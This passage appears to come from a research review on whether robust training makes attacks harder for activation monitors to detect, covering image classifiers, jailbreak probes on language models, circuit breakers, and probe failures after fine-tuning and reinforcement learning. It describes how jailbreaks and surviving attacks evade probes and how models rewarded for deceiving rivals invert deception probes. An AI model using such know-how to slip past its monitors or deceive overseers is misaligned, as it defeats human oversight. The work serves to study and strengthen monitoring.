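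Reducing superposition doesn't necessarily weaken the trace. If robust training halved the overlaps in the example, the same attack would add only 0.5. The attacker could make up the difference by activating the 50 features twice as strongly, which would make the input more unusual, or by activating feature $j$ itself, which would make the input more like a genuine example. The attacker is limited to the second option only when the overlaps are close to zero.

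Stevinson and colleagues tested that extreme case with a small artificial classifier. When its inner layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, it stored the classes at right angles to one another, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change that altered the answer also altered the true class, so a monitor would have had nothing to detect. With a third as many dimensions as classes, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched the theory's predictions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

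Stevinson and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made the classifier label a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. Across CIFAR-10 attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. A monitor could look for such side effects. But widening the layer only raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 13.8%, so most of its vulnerability must have had other causes. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, and leave the effect of adversarial training to future work.

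### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied adversarial training in a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. The attacker could change an input by up to 10% of the average length of an input vector to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Adversarially trained models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models trained on equally sparse data.

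They also compared the activation patterns of one ordinary and one robust toy model. In the ordinary model, normal inputs activated few features, while attacked inputs activated many features that interfered with each other. In the robust model, normal and attacked inputs produced similarly sparse patterns. The average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model.

This is the most direct illustration of how robust training could hide an attack, but the near-normal pattern may simply mean that the attack failed. An attack of a given size does less damage to the robust version, and because the toy model reconstructs its input, there is no wrong class to count as a success.

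Gorton and Lewis studied real networks by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of ImageNet-trained ResNet18 classifiers with four levels of robustness. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation.

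*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2022) examines feature maps, the grids of activations that an image network computes, in many robust classifiers, including ResNet18 models from the same public collection. The robust classifiers had more feature maps that were nearly copies of each other. Repetitive activations should be easier to reconstruct whether or not there is less superposition.

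*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. The study estimates how many dimensions a network would need to store its features without interference, and compares that with the number it has. Adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was demanding for the size of the network, but could increase the number of features when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare. If hidden attacks depend on reduced superposition, they may be less common in large networks with easy tasks.

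### Which features adversarial training drops

For an attack to be hidden, a network may have to discard its non-robust features, not just ignore them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this in the same toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi made 30 features robust by multiplying their values by 6.0 and 70 non-robust by multiplying theirs by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70, meaning that they had almost no influence on the inner layer, so a monitor there could not read them. The ordinary model dropped no features at two of these levels.

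The result is clean largely because of the set-up. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the input's average length, and the robust features make up nearly all of that length. By a rough calculation, the budget was five to eight times the full value of an active non-robust feature. An attacker could therefore overwhelm any of these features, so they are of little use to a model trained under such attacks. The toy model has no classes, whereas non-robust features in photographs help with classification, and adversarial training has to trade that benefit against the risk of attack.

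Elimadi also left out the sparsest data, in which each feature is absent at least 98% of the time, because both kinds of model keep all their features on such data. Features in real networks may well be that sparse, as they were in the dictionary Tillman and Mossing used for a language model.

### What robust networks keep

Real robust classifiers seem to keep some information that they don't use. Carletti and colleagues took adversarially trained classifiers, froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on normal images. If the frozen layers had discarded everything non-robust, the new last layer would have had nothing fragile to use. Instead, accuracy on normal images generally rose and accuracy under attack fell. These are their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with the attacker's Euclidean budget equal to the one used in training:

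| Budget | Normal images, original last layer | Normal images, retrained | Under attack, original last layer | Under attack, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.3% | 88.8% | 68.3% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 72.2% | 33.4% | 20.4% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 56.5% | 16.3% | 4.9% |

At a budget of 2, the retrained classifier correctly classified 8 more of every 100 normal images than the original did, using the same activations. So the activations contained useful information that the original last layer made little use of but a probe could read. If an attack changed only what the original last layer relies on, this other information would still indicate the true class, and a monitor could detect the contradiction.

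However, the effect is tiny at a budget of 0.5, which is closer to the budgets in most tests of detectors. The experiment also doesn't show what happens to the ignored information when somebody attacks the original classifier. The retrained classifier's low accuracy under attack shows that an attacker can alter this information, and an attack on the original might do so by accident. Running both last layers on the same attacked images would show whether this happens, and disagreement between them would be a simple alarm.

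### Stable activations and normal activations

Several studies measure how far an attack moves a network's activations, which is related to detection but not the same. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) used centred kernel alignment, a score for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same images. In adversarially trained networks, the activations for normal and attacked images were very similar, whatever the learning method. Jones and colleagues reported much the same in 2022.

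Similar activations on attacked and clean images don't show that attacks on robust models are invisible, because the similarity could come mostly from attacks that failed. A successful attack must change the last layer's activations, since the model's answer depends on them. A monitor can miss even a large change if the new activations resemble those of normal images from another class, and it can detect a small change if the new activations are unusual for any class.

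In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured these movements in 48 small networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained three of the networks normally and 45 adversarially, using three types of single-step attack and five attack budgets. Their main measure was displacement, the average distance between an image's activations before and after the attack, divided by the typical distance between two normal images. They computed it after reducing the activations to three dimensions.

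They report that ranking defences by accuracy can give the opposite order to ranking them by how stable their activations are. Networks trained on only one type of attack lost the least accuracy when each network faced the type it had trained on. But at medium and larger attack budgets, the activations of these networks moved the most on average across all three types of attack.

Much of this disagreement comes from unequal tests. The attack on which those networks did so well was by far the weakest: at the largest budget, it changed images by an average Euclidean length of 0.64, compared with 2.63 for the strongest. When all the networks faced the strongest attack, accuracy and displacement gave the same order:

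| Network | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy under strongest attack | Displacement | Displacement per lost answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.3% | 3.8% | 0.414 | 0.48 |
| Trained on the weakest attack | 91.4% | 19.2% | 0.300 | 0.42 |
| Trained on the strongest attack | 85.9% | 53.3% | 0.206 | 0.63 |

No robust network's activations moved further than the ordinary network's in any of the 45 comparisons. The last column roughly estimates the displacement from successful attacks alone. It divides the average displacement by the fraction of images that lost their correct answer, which assumes that failed attacks moved nothing. On that assumption, successful attacks moved the most robust network's activations further than the ordinary network's. This overestimates the displacement, because failed attacks also move activations somewhat, but it shows that a lower average could come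 entirely from attacks that failed.

Ismalej and colleagues also tested whether the activations of 1,000 attacked images and their originals could have come from the same distribution. At the second-largest budget, their measure of the difference was about 0.0096 for the ordinary network and 0.0032 for the network trained on the strongest attack. The difference was still statistically significant for the robust network, so some trace of the attack survived, but a trace detectable across 1,000 images may be too weak to flag any one of them. The difference could also reflect unequal numbers of attacked images moving between classes.

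### The missing test

None of the manifold, superposition and geometry studies in this section measured how well a detector separates attacked inputs from normal ones on robust and ordinary models. Gorton and Lewis came close by counting how many sparse-autoencoder features each ImageNet image activated before and after an attack. In the last part of the network, normal images activated 126 features on average, and images from a strong attack with many small steps activated 351. If the counts are roughly bell-shaped and the reported standard errors describe variation between images, counting active features would separate these two groups almost perfectly. For an attack with one large step, the average was 128 and the implied AUROC was only about 0.53, although the AUROC was about 0.91 in an earlier part of the network. Gorton and Lewis also trained autoencoders on robust classifiers, but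 they don't report how these counts compare between robust and ordinary classifiers.

EleutherAI did measure detection in its image experiment, but it tested only one robust model and did not report how often the attacks succeeded. A better test would apply the same detectors to a series of models that differ only in how robust they are. Public collections already contain suitable ImageNet classifiers, including those used by Carletti and colleagues and by Gorton and Lewis.

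The experimenter would adjust the attack's budget for each model until the attack fooled the same share of images, say half, and then score only the successful attacks, so that failed ones don't distort the comparison. The stopping rule should also be the same throughout. Matching the success rate means allowing larger changes on robust models, so the experimenter should repeat the test at a fixed budget and report the share of all attempts that both succeed and escape detection.

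The detectors should include at least the Mahalanobis distance with a mean for each class, a probe, a count of active autoencoder features and the model's own confidence, all fitted separately for each model. Normal images that the model misclassifies would be a useful control, because a detector that flags them as often as attacks is detecting errors in general.

If AUROC fell steadily towards 0.5 as robustness increased, robust training would be hiding attacks from those detectors. If it levelled off well above 0.5, some trace would remain even in very robust models, as the dimpled manifold model suggests. A useful further test would be to run the same attacked images through an ordinary network and apply the detectors to its activations. If detection worked there but failed on the robust model, the attacked images would still be abnormal, and a defender could monitor the ordinary network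 alongside the robust one.

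## Whether the image results hold for language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, and some of it depends on facts about images that have no counterpart in text. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly, but text is made of separate tokens, and a jailbreak doesn't have to be a small change. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) gives an example in which a harmful request and its disguised version have no wording in common. Without a limit on the size of the change, nothing keeps the attacker close to a decision boundary, so the margin argument for robust training does not carry over.

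Another difference is that most monitors for language models are probes for harmful content. An attacked picture of a cat still shows a cat, so an image monitor can only detect the attack itself. A jailbreak has to convey the harmful request for the model to answer it, and the answer is harmful too. A probe can therefore detect that content and flag the jailbreak, even if the text is not at all unusual.

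If the activations for an attacked image stay close to those for the original, the attack looks normal, because the original was a normal image. A jailbreak, however, starts from a plain harmful request, which a good probe flags. Robust training that keeps the jailbreak's activations close to those of the plain request should therefore make the jailbreak easier to detect.

### Probes and ordinary jailbreaks

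Bailey and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama 3 8B to separate harmless conversations from harmful requests with harmful answers. The training data contained no jailbreaks. They then tested the probes on successful jailbreaks made with a range of well-known methods. For the median type of jailbreak, linear probes and small neural networks caught over 90% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Probes that read the activations for the model's answer did better than those that read only the last token of the prompt. This test used fixed attacks, and the same kinds of probe failed when attackers tried to evade them.

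Probes may do well on language models because a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing without removing the signs of harm from its activations. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that close the user's message, the activations clustered by whether the model would refuse.

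To check that the two signals were separate, the researchers added a question to harmless prompts asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the activations in the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while pushing them in the refusal direction generally did not. For some types of jailbreak, the refusal signal was low but the harmfulness signal was still high. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in the model Qwen2 recognized 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to classify harmful text.

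*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe combined with a small external classifier could be more robust than that classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute. The mistakes of a probe and an external classifier also overlapped less than those of two external classifiers.

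### Anomaly detection in "quirky" models

Anomaly detectors are less reliable on language models than on image models. In the main test, Johnston and colleagues used "quirky" versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B that answered correctly or by a faulty rule, depending on the name in the prompt.

An earlier version of the test used one name for each behaviour, which let a detector succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the "correct" names, then tested them on hard questions with names of both kinds that the detectors had not seen. To do well, a detector had to treat new names and harder questions as normal and still flag the faulty rule. The average AUROCs across tasks were:

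| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, trusted data only | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Best detector using trusted data only | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Best offline detector | 0.94 | 0.79 |

An offline detector also has access to the unlabeled test inputs before it scores them. The best one rescales activations so that trusted data vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test data vary most. If many test inputs are anomalous in the same way, this direction points towards them, and the detector gives it extra weight.

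Detection varied widely between tasks. On Llama's five arithmetic tasks, the average AUROC across detectors ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. On two other tasks, about city populations and the sentiment of a text, it was 0.49 and 0.53, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule. EleutherAI called these results discouraging because a model can misbehave clearly without the detectors flagging it.

The best predictor of a detector's success was how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in activation space. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

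$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the mean activations for normal and faulty prompts, and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of all the activations added up over every direction. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

A rough calculation shows why such small values matter. Suppose activations vary equally and independently in 4,096 dimensions. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. With $S = 0.01$, the faulty rule adds $0.01 \times 4{,}096 \approx 41$, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. With $S = 0.1$, it adds 410, and the AUROC is above 0.99. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the close match with the measured thresholds is partly luck.

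A probe would do much better in the same situation. At $S = 0.01$, the two means are still $\sqrt{41} \approx 6.4$ standard deviations apart along the line between them. A probe that had learned this direction from labelled examples could ignore the other 4,095 directions and separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. The offline detector falls in between because it can partly find the direction without labels.

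EleutherAI found that Llama separated the two kinds of prompt less than Mistral did. The separation in activations was only weakly correlated with the separation in the models' outputs ($R^2 = 0.09$), so a large change in behaviour need not come with a large change in activations. More elaborate detectors, including one that used a sparse autoencoder, performed similarly to the Mahalanobis distance. Detectors based on attribution patching were worse overall, but they sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed, as in EleutherAI's experiment with a robust image classifier.

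### How developers train robustness into language models

Adversarial training for images follows the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change to the pixels. Text has no such gradient, because there is nothing between one token and the next. Developers therefore often make the change inside the network. Latent adversarial training adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the activations $h$ at a chosen layer:

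$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta, h+\delta, y)\Big].$$

This is the same formula as for images, except that $h$ replaces the input and $y$ is the response the developer wants, such as a refusal. The developer hopes that a model that withstands every small disturbance of its activations will also withstand prompts that cause such disturbances.

Refusal-feature adversarial training avoids the search for the worst disturbance. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found that successful jailbreaks tend to move activations away from the average for harmful prompts and towards the average for harmless ones. Their method subtracts one average from the other to get the "refusal feature", a direction $\hat{r}$ of length 1. During training, it removes this direction from the activations of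 some harmful prompts,

$$h \leftarrow h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}h,$$

and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The model changes as it learns, so the method recomputes $\hat{r}$ every four training steps.

Circuit breakers work differently. They change how the model represents harmful content, so that it cannot continue with a coherent harmful answer. As Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, explain, the training loss for harmful examples is

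$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big),$$

where $h_{\text{old}}$ is the original model's activation and $h_{\text{new}}$ the activation of the model in training. The loss reaches zero once the two are at right angles. A second loss keeps the activations for harmless examples as they were.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four types of jailbreak. The figures for circuit breakers come from Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, and the others from Yu and colleagues. The two groups used different attacks, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

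| Method | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | Llama 3 8B | 17% | 9% |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training | Llama 3 8B | 17% | 8% |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training | Mistral 7B | 71% | 18% |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training | Gemma 7B | 35% | 9% |
| Circuit breakers | Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 12% |
| Circuit breakers | Qwen 2.5 7B | 63% | 51% |

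Training Llama 3 8B to refuse the same harmful requests without removing the refusal feature left the rate at 17%, so the gain came from removing it. Circuit breakers helped Qwen much less than Llama. Their benefit also depends on the kind of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an average success rate of 3.8% for single-message attacks that the circuit-breaker model had not seen in training. In their own test, 54% of attacks spread over several messages succeeded against it, compared with 64% against the ordinary model.

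The most recent of these methods, activation consistency training, trains a model to process a disguised request as it would the plain one. Shah and colleagues pair each harmful request with a jailbreak that asks for the same thing, and minimize

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\lVert h'_{\ell,t}-h_{\ell,t}\rVert^2.$$

Here $h$ is the original model's activation for the plain request, $h'$ is the new model's activation for the jailbreak, and the sum is over every layer $\ell$ and every token $t$ in the ending that both prompts share. This ending is usually about six fixed markers that close the user's message and open the model's reply.

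This training cut the success rate of static jailbreaks to 4% or less on four of five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Attackers trained against each model succeeded almost every time without the defence, but almost never against three of the five defended models. The method was weaker against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, and one model remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks of this kind. The training also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by a few points.

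Earlier, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) found that training for consistent outputs protected better against jailbreaks than training for consistent activations, though activation training hardly affected how often the model refused harmless requests. Shah and colleagues found that activation training protected most reasoning models better under adaptive attack. They suggest that output training makes refusal depend on the model's written reasoning, whereas activation training determines whether the model refuses before the reasoning begins. When they replaced the reasoning with a version that favored complying, models trained on activations still refused, while models trained on outputs often complied.

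### What this does to the representation of harm

These methods should affect monitors in different ways. Activation consistency training should help probes directly. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the scores of a jailbreak and the plain request can differ by at most

$$|w^{\top}h' - w^{\top}h| \le \lVert w\rVert\, \lVert h'-h\rVert.$$

If $w$ has length 1 and the plain request scores 3 above the alarm threshold, the jailbreak can avoid the alarm only if its activation is more than 3 away from the plain request's activation. The training reduces this distance, but only at the last few tokens of the prompt and only for attacks similar enough to the training examples. Shah and colleagues did not test any monitors.

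Circuit breakers might help anomaly detectors most, because they move the activations for harmful content away from their original positions. Bullwinkel and colleagues plotted activations along the two directions of greatest variation. Harmful and harmless examples overlapped heavily in the ordinary model but formed clearly separate groups in the circuit-breaker model.

The effect of latent adversarial training is harder to predict. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B. They took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, computed the difference in activations for each pair, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of these differences:

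| Training | First direction | Second direction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Adversarial training on the input embeddings | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 74% |

The researchers had expected the disturbances used in latent adversarial training to spread refusal over more directions, but the training concentrated it in two. This could make harmful prompts easier for a probe to detect. If they all differ from harmless ones in the same few ways, a probe needs fewer labelled examples to learn the difference, and what it learns is more likely to apply to new kinds of request. But a probe that uses only the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts might miss much of the second direction, so the defender may need a probe with trained weights.

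A signal can be more concentrated without being stronger. If every difference shrank to a tenth of its size, the percentages in the table would stay the same, but the differences would be much harder for a probe to distinguish from ordinary variation. Abbas and colleagues did report that harmful and harmless prompts looked less separable after latent adversarial training.

A concentrated signal is also easier to remove. When the researchers deleted each model's own refusal direction, the model with latent adversarial training refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the ordinary model and 38% for the one trained on embeddings. A probe that relies on the same direction could be similarly fragile. All of these results come from versions of a single model, and none of them measure a probe's accuracy.

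Refusal-feature training may instead make attacks easier for activation monitors to detect. It forces the model to refuse without its most obvious internal sign of harm, so the model has to use other signs, which a probe could then read too. Nobody seems to have checked this.

### Monitors on robustly trained models

The most direct evidence comes from Bailey and colleagues. They found that probes often missed attacks that succeeded against robustly trained models, even though the attacks weren't designed to evade the probes. However, one anomaly detector did better on the circuit-breaker model than on the ordinary one.

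On its own, the probe result seems to strongly support the view that robust training hides attacks, although probes that read the model's answer still flagged most of these attacks on the circuit-breaker model. They gave the attacks much lower scores than plain harmful requests.

The anomaly detector's improvement gives some support to the view that robust training helps detection. It is the opposite of EleutherAI's image result, in which an anomaly detector fell to chance on a robust model. Bailey and colleagues think the detector improved because circuit breakers make the activations for harmful content more unusual. If so, the benefit comes from circuit breakers rather than robustness itself, since ordinary adversarial training doesn't reward a network for moving the activations for attacks away from normal ones.

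The theory from image models is that robust training removes the fragile features that reveal an attack. This doesn't explain the probes' failure well either, because a language model that answers a harmful request still has to represent what the request is about.

### Attacks that the model itself missed

Bailey and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. A model that refuses harmful requests must contain something like its own harmfulness detector. An attack succeeds only if it gets past that detector, and a probe trained on the same activations may well miss the same attacks. On this account, robust training blocks the attacks that are easy to recognize, and the few that still succeed are hard for both the model and the probe to detect.

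The results of Chua and colleagues show how large this selection effect could be. Their method, HARC, trains a model so that the signals for harmfulness and refusal rise together on harmful content, both in the prompt and in the answer. Of the four types of attack they tried, the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B already represented the prompts of one type much like harmless prompts. After training, that type was by far the most successful:

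| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average success, other three types | Success, harmless-looking type | Its share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46% | 35% | 20% |
| Circuit breakers | 7% | 28% | 58% |
| HARC | 3% | 29% | 78% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of attempts with each type of attack. If a monitor caught every success of the other three types and none of the harmless-looking type, its detection rate would fall from 80% on the ordinary model to 42% with circuit breakers and 22% with HARC, even though no attack had become harder to detect. The share of all attempts that succeeded undetected would fall from about 9% to about 7%.

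Chua and colleagues argue that HARC could not strengthen signals that were almost absent to begin with, because the training signal vanishes when an activation is at right angles to the harmfulness direction. This explanation is doubtful, since a cosine changes fastest at that angle. The training data may instead have contained too few prompts of this type. Yu and colleagues noticed something similar in a few attacks that still worked after refusal-feature training. These attacks tended to put the model in contexts very different from the prompts used to compute the feature.

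Running the same attacks through an ordinary model would help distinguish hiding from selection. Probes on that model should still detect the attacks if robust training has hidden them, but should miss them too if the surviving attacks were hard to recognize all along.

Bullwinkel and colleagues come close to running this test. They studied five conversations that had got past a circuit-breaker model, and probes on that model and on the ordinary one both mostly classified the final answers as harmless. The probes were otherwise accurate, scoring 99.9% and 99.7% on new examples of the kind they had trained on. This result favours selection, but the sample is small, and the researchers caution that the probes had trained only on single exchanges and might have been responding to something other than harmfulness. Bailey and colleagues attacked each model separately, so their evidence doesn't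 show how the same attacks would look on both models and can't settle the question.

Because of selection, whether an attack evades a monitor may depend on more than the attacker's knowledge of that monitor. Nobody aimed the attacks in these experiments at the probes, so the probes should have caught them if only that knowledge mattered. But an attack on a robust model has to defeat the model's own detector to succeed, and a probe on the same activations may be similar enough to fail too. A static attack on a robust model is then partly an adaptive attack on the probe. High detection rates for ordinary jailbreaks on ordinary models are therefore a poor guide to how well the same probe will work on a robust model.

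If selection is the main cause, the remedy is a monitor whose mistakes differ from the model's. One way to build one is to monitor activations on the answer. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal often returned while the ordinary model was writing a harmful answer, even when it had been missing from the activations on the prompt. This fits Bailey and colleagues' better results with probes on answers. Another way is to choose carefully which position in the prompt to monitor. A probe that mainly reads the refusal signal adds little protection, because it flags requests the model would refuse anyway.

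A defender can also add a classifier that doesn't use the model's activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that probes and external classifiers tend to make different mistakes, which suggests that such a classifier would catch some attacks that both the model and its probe miss.

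## What happens to a monitor when the model it reads is retrained

A monitor can stop working even without an attacker, because developers keep changing the model it reads. They compress the model to run it more cheaply, fine-tune it for a new use, or train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. These changes can alter the model's activations, but a probe keeps the weights it learned on the old version. Robust training also changes the model, so a probe trained beforehand may miss attacks simply because it is out of date.

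### Lost and misread information

When an old probe fails on a retrained model, the information it was trained to detect may be gone from the activations, or it may still be there in a form the old probe misreads. Training a new probe on the retrained model fixes the failure only if the information is still there.

The old probe's accuracy doesn't reveal which has happened. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread in every direction, and their means are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. A linear probe whose direction is at an angle $\alpha$ to the line between the means has

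$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\cos\alpha}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. With $\Delta = 3$ and a perfectly aligned probe, the AUROC is 0.98. If retraining turns the line between the means by 80 degrees, the old probe drops to 0.64, but a new one would get back to 0.98. If retraining instead shrinks $\Delta$ to 0.52 without turning the line, the old probe also drops to 0.64, and no new probe can do better. A turn of 120 degrees would push the old probe down to 0.14, well below chance, with no loss of information at all.

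Retraining can also move all the scores up or down together. This leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the alarm threshold stops working. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a probe that gives positive scores to problems whose answers can be derived. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning, the unchanged probe still had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 in ten runs. But its average score for problems whose answers could not be derived was now between +2 and +13, so with the original threshold of zero it would have classified a typical one as derivable.

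Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, sort tests of a retrained model by how much of the old monitor the defender keeps:

| Level | Monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer |
| 4 | A probe at a different layer of the same model |
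| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output |

If a monitor fails at level 1 but works at level 2, the information is still in the layer, but the old probe was decoding it incorrectly. Failure at level 3 suggests that the layer no longer contains the information, though a better detector might still find it. Success at level 5 provides no evidence about the retrained model's own activations.

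Fel and colleagues saw several of these outcomes in an image model they trained to tell land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, every land bird had a land background and every water bird a water background, so the model could have classified the birds from the background alone. The researchers penalized it for relying on the background, then checked whether probes could still read the background from its activations.

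When the penalty always acted along one direction, the model moved the information about the background to another direction. When the direction was recomputed during training, some versions of the penalty made the activations for the two backgrounds merge. With those versions, even new nonlinear probes failed at the last layer, so the information seems to have been lost.

They also tried LEACE, an existing method that gives the two groups the same mean so that linear probes cannot separate them. At a middle layer, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The two groups still varied in different directions, which a nonlinear probe can detect. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again, so a defender who tested only linear probes at the middle layer would have wrongly concluded that the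 information was gone.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make monitors unreliable, even though most of it has nothing to do with them. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then tested the same probes after twelve kinds of model update.

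Some updates used quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. Others used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Developers call the added part an adapter. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantized model. The results cover 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and random seed:

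| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three types) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of the tests of probes for private information, compared with 8% for refusal probes. AUROC also understated the practical damage. For harmfulness probes, the median drop in AUROC was only 0.024, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

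Most of this loss came from the old probes misreading the new activations. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The defender runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map $A$ (not the LoRA matrix) that turns each new activation $h'$ into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then scores $Ah'$ instead of $h'$. In a separate test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the lenient standard of recovering half of the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. The probes for private information returned almost exactly to their original accuracy.

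In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found both kinds of failure in models trained on synthetic text. After 1,500 more steps of training, old probes performed close to chance, but a similar map restored their accuracy in all nine cases tested. Training with a different objective, which pulled activations towards versions rebuilt from text descriptions of them, made new probes fail as well. The model still predicted text as well as before, so the developer could not have detected the problem from its ordinary performance.

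### Deception probes after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to degrade some probes more. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites Taufeeque and colleagues, who tested deception probes on four language models. After reinforcement learning that did not use the probe, the mean AUROC outside the probe's original domain was 0.376, below the 0.5 expected from chance, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

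An AUROC well below 0.5 means the scores still carry some information, with the wrong sign. If the information had disappeared, the AUROC should have moved towards 0.5, so this result doesn't show that the models learned to hide their deception. The large standard deviation also means the average describes individual results poorly.

Jayabahu shows how a probe can end up with the wrong sign even though the truth is still easy to read. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. If a developer trains a "truth" probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give always match in the training data, so the data cannot determine which of the two the probe learns to read.

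With rivals, the two are always opposites. Swapping the labels of the two classes turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1.$$

A probe that scores 0.006 as a detector of the truth therefore scores 0.994 as a detector of the answer the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu compared such probes with probes trained on both kinds of conversation, using the last layer and new conversations with rivals:

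| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, probe trained on allies only | AUROC, probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, told to deceive rivals | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, but gives rivals one fixed answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

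The third model had no reinforcement learning on the game, so a probe can give inverted readings even without that training. In every case, a probe trained on both honest and deceptive contexts recovered the true bit perfectly.

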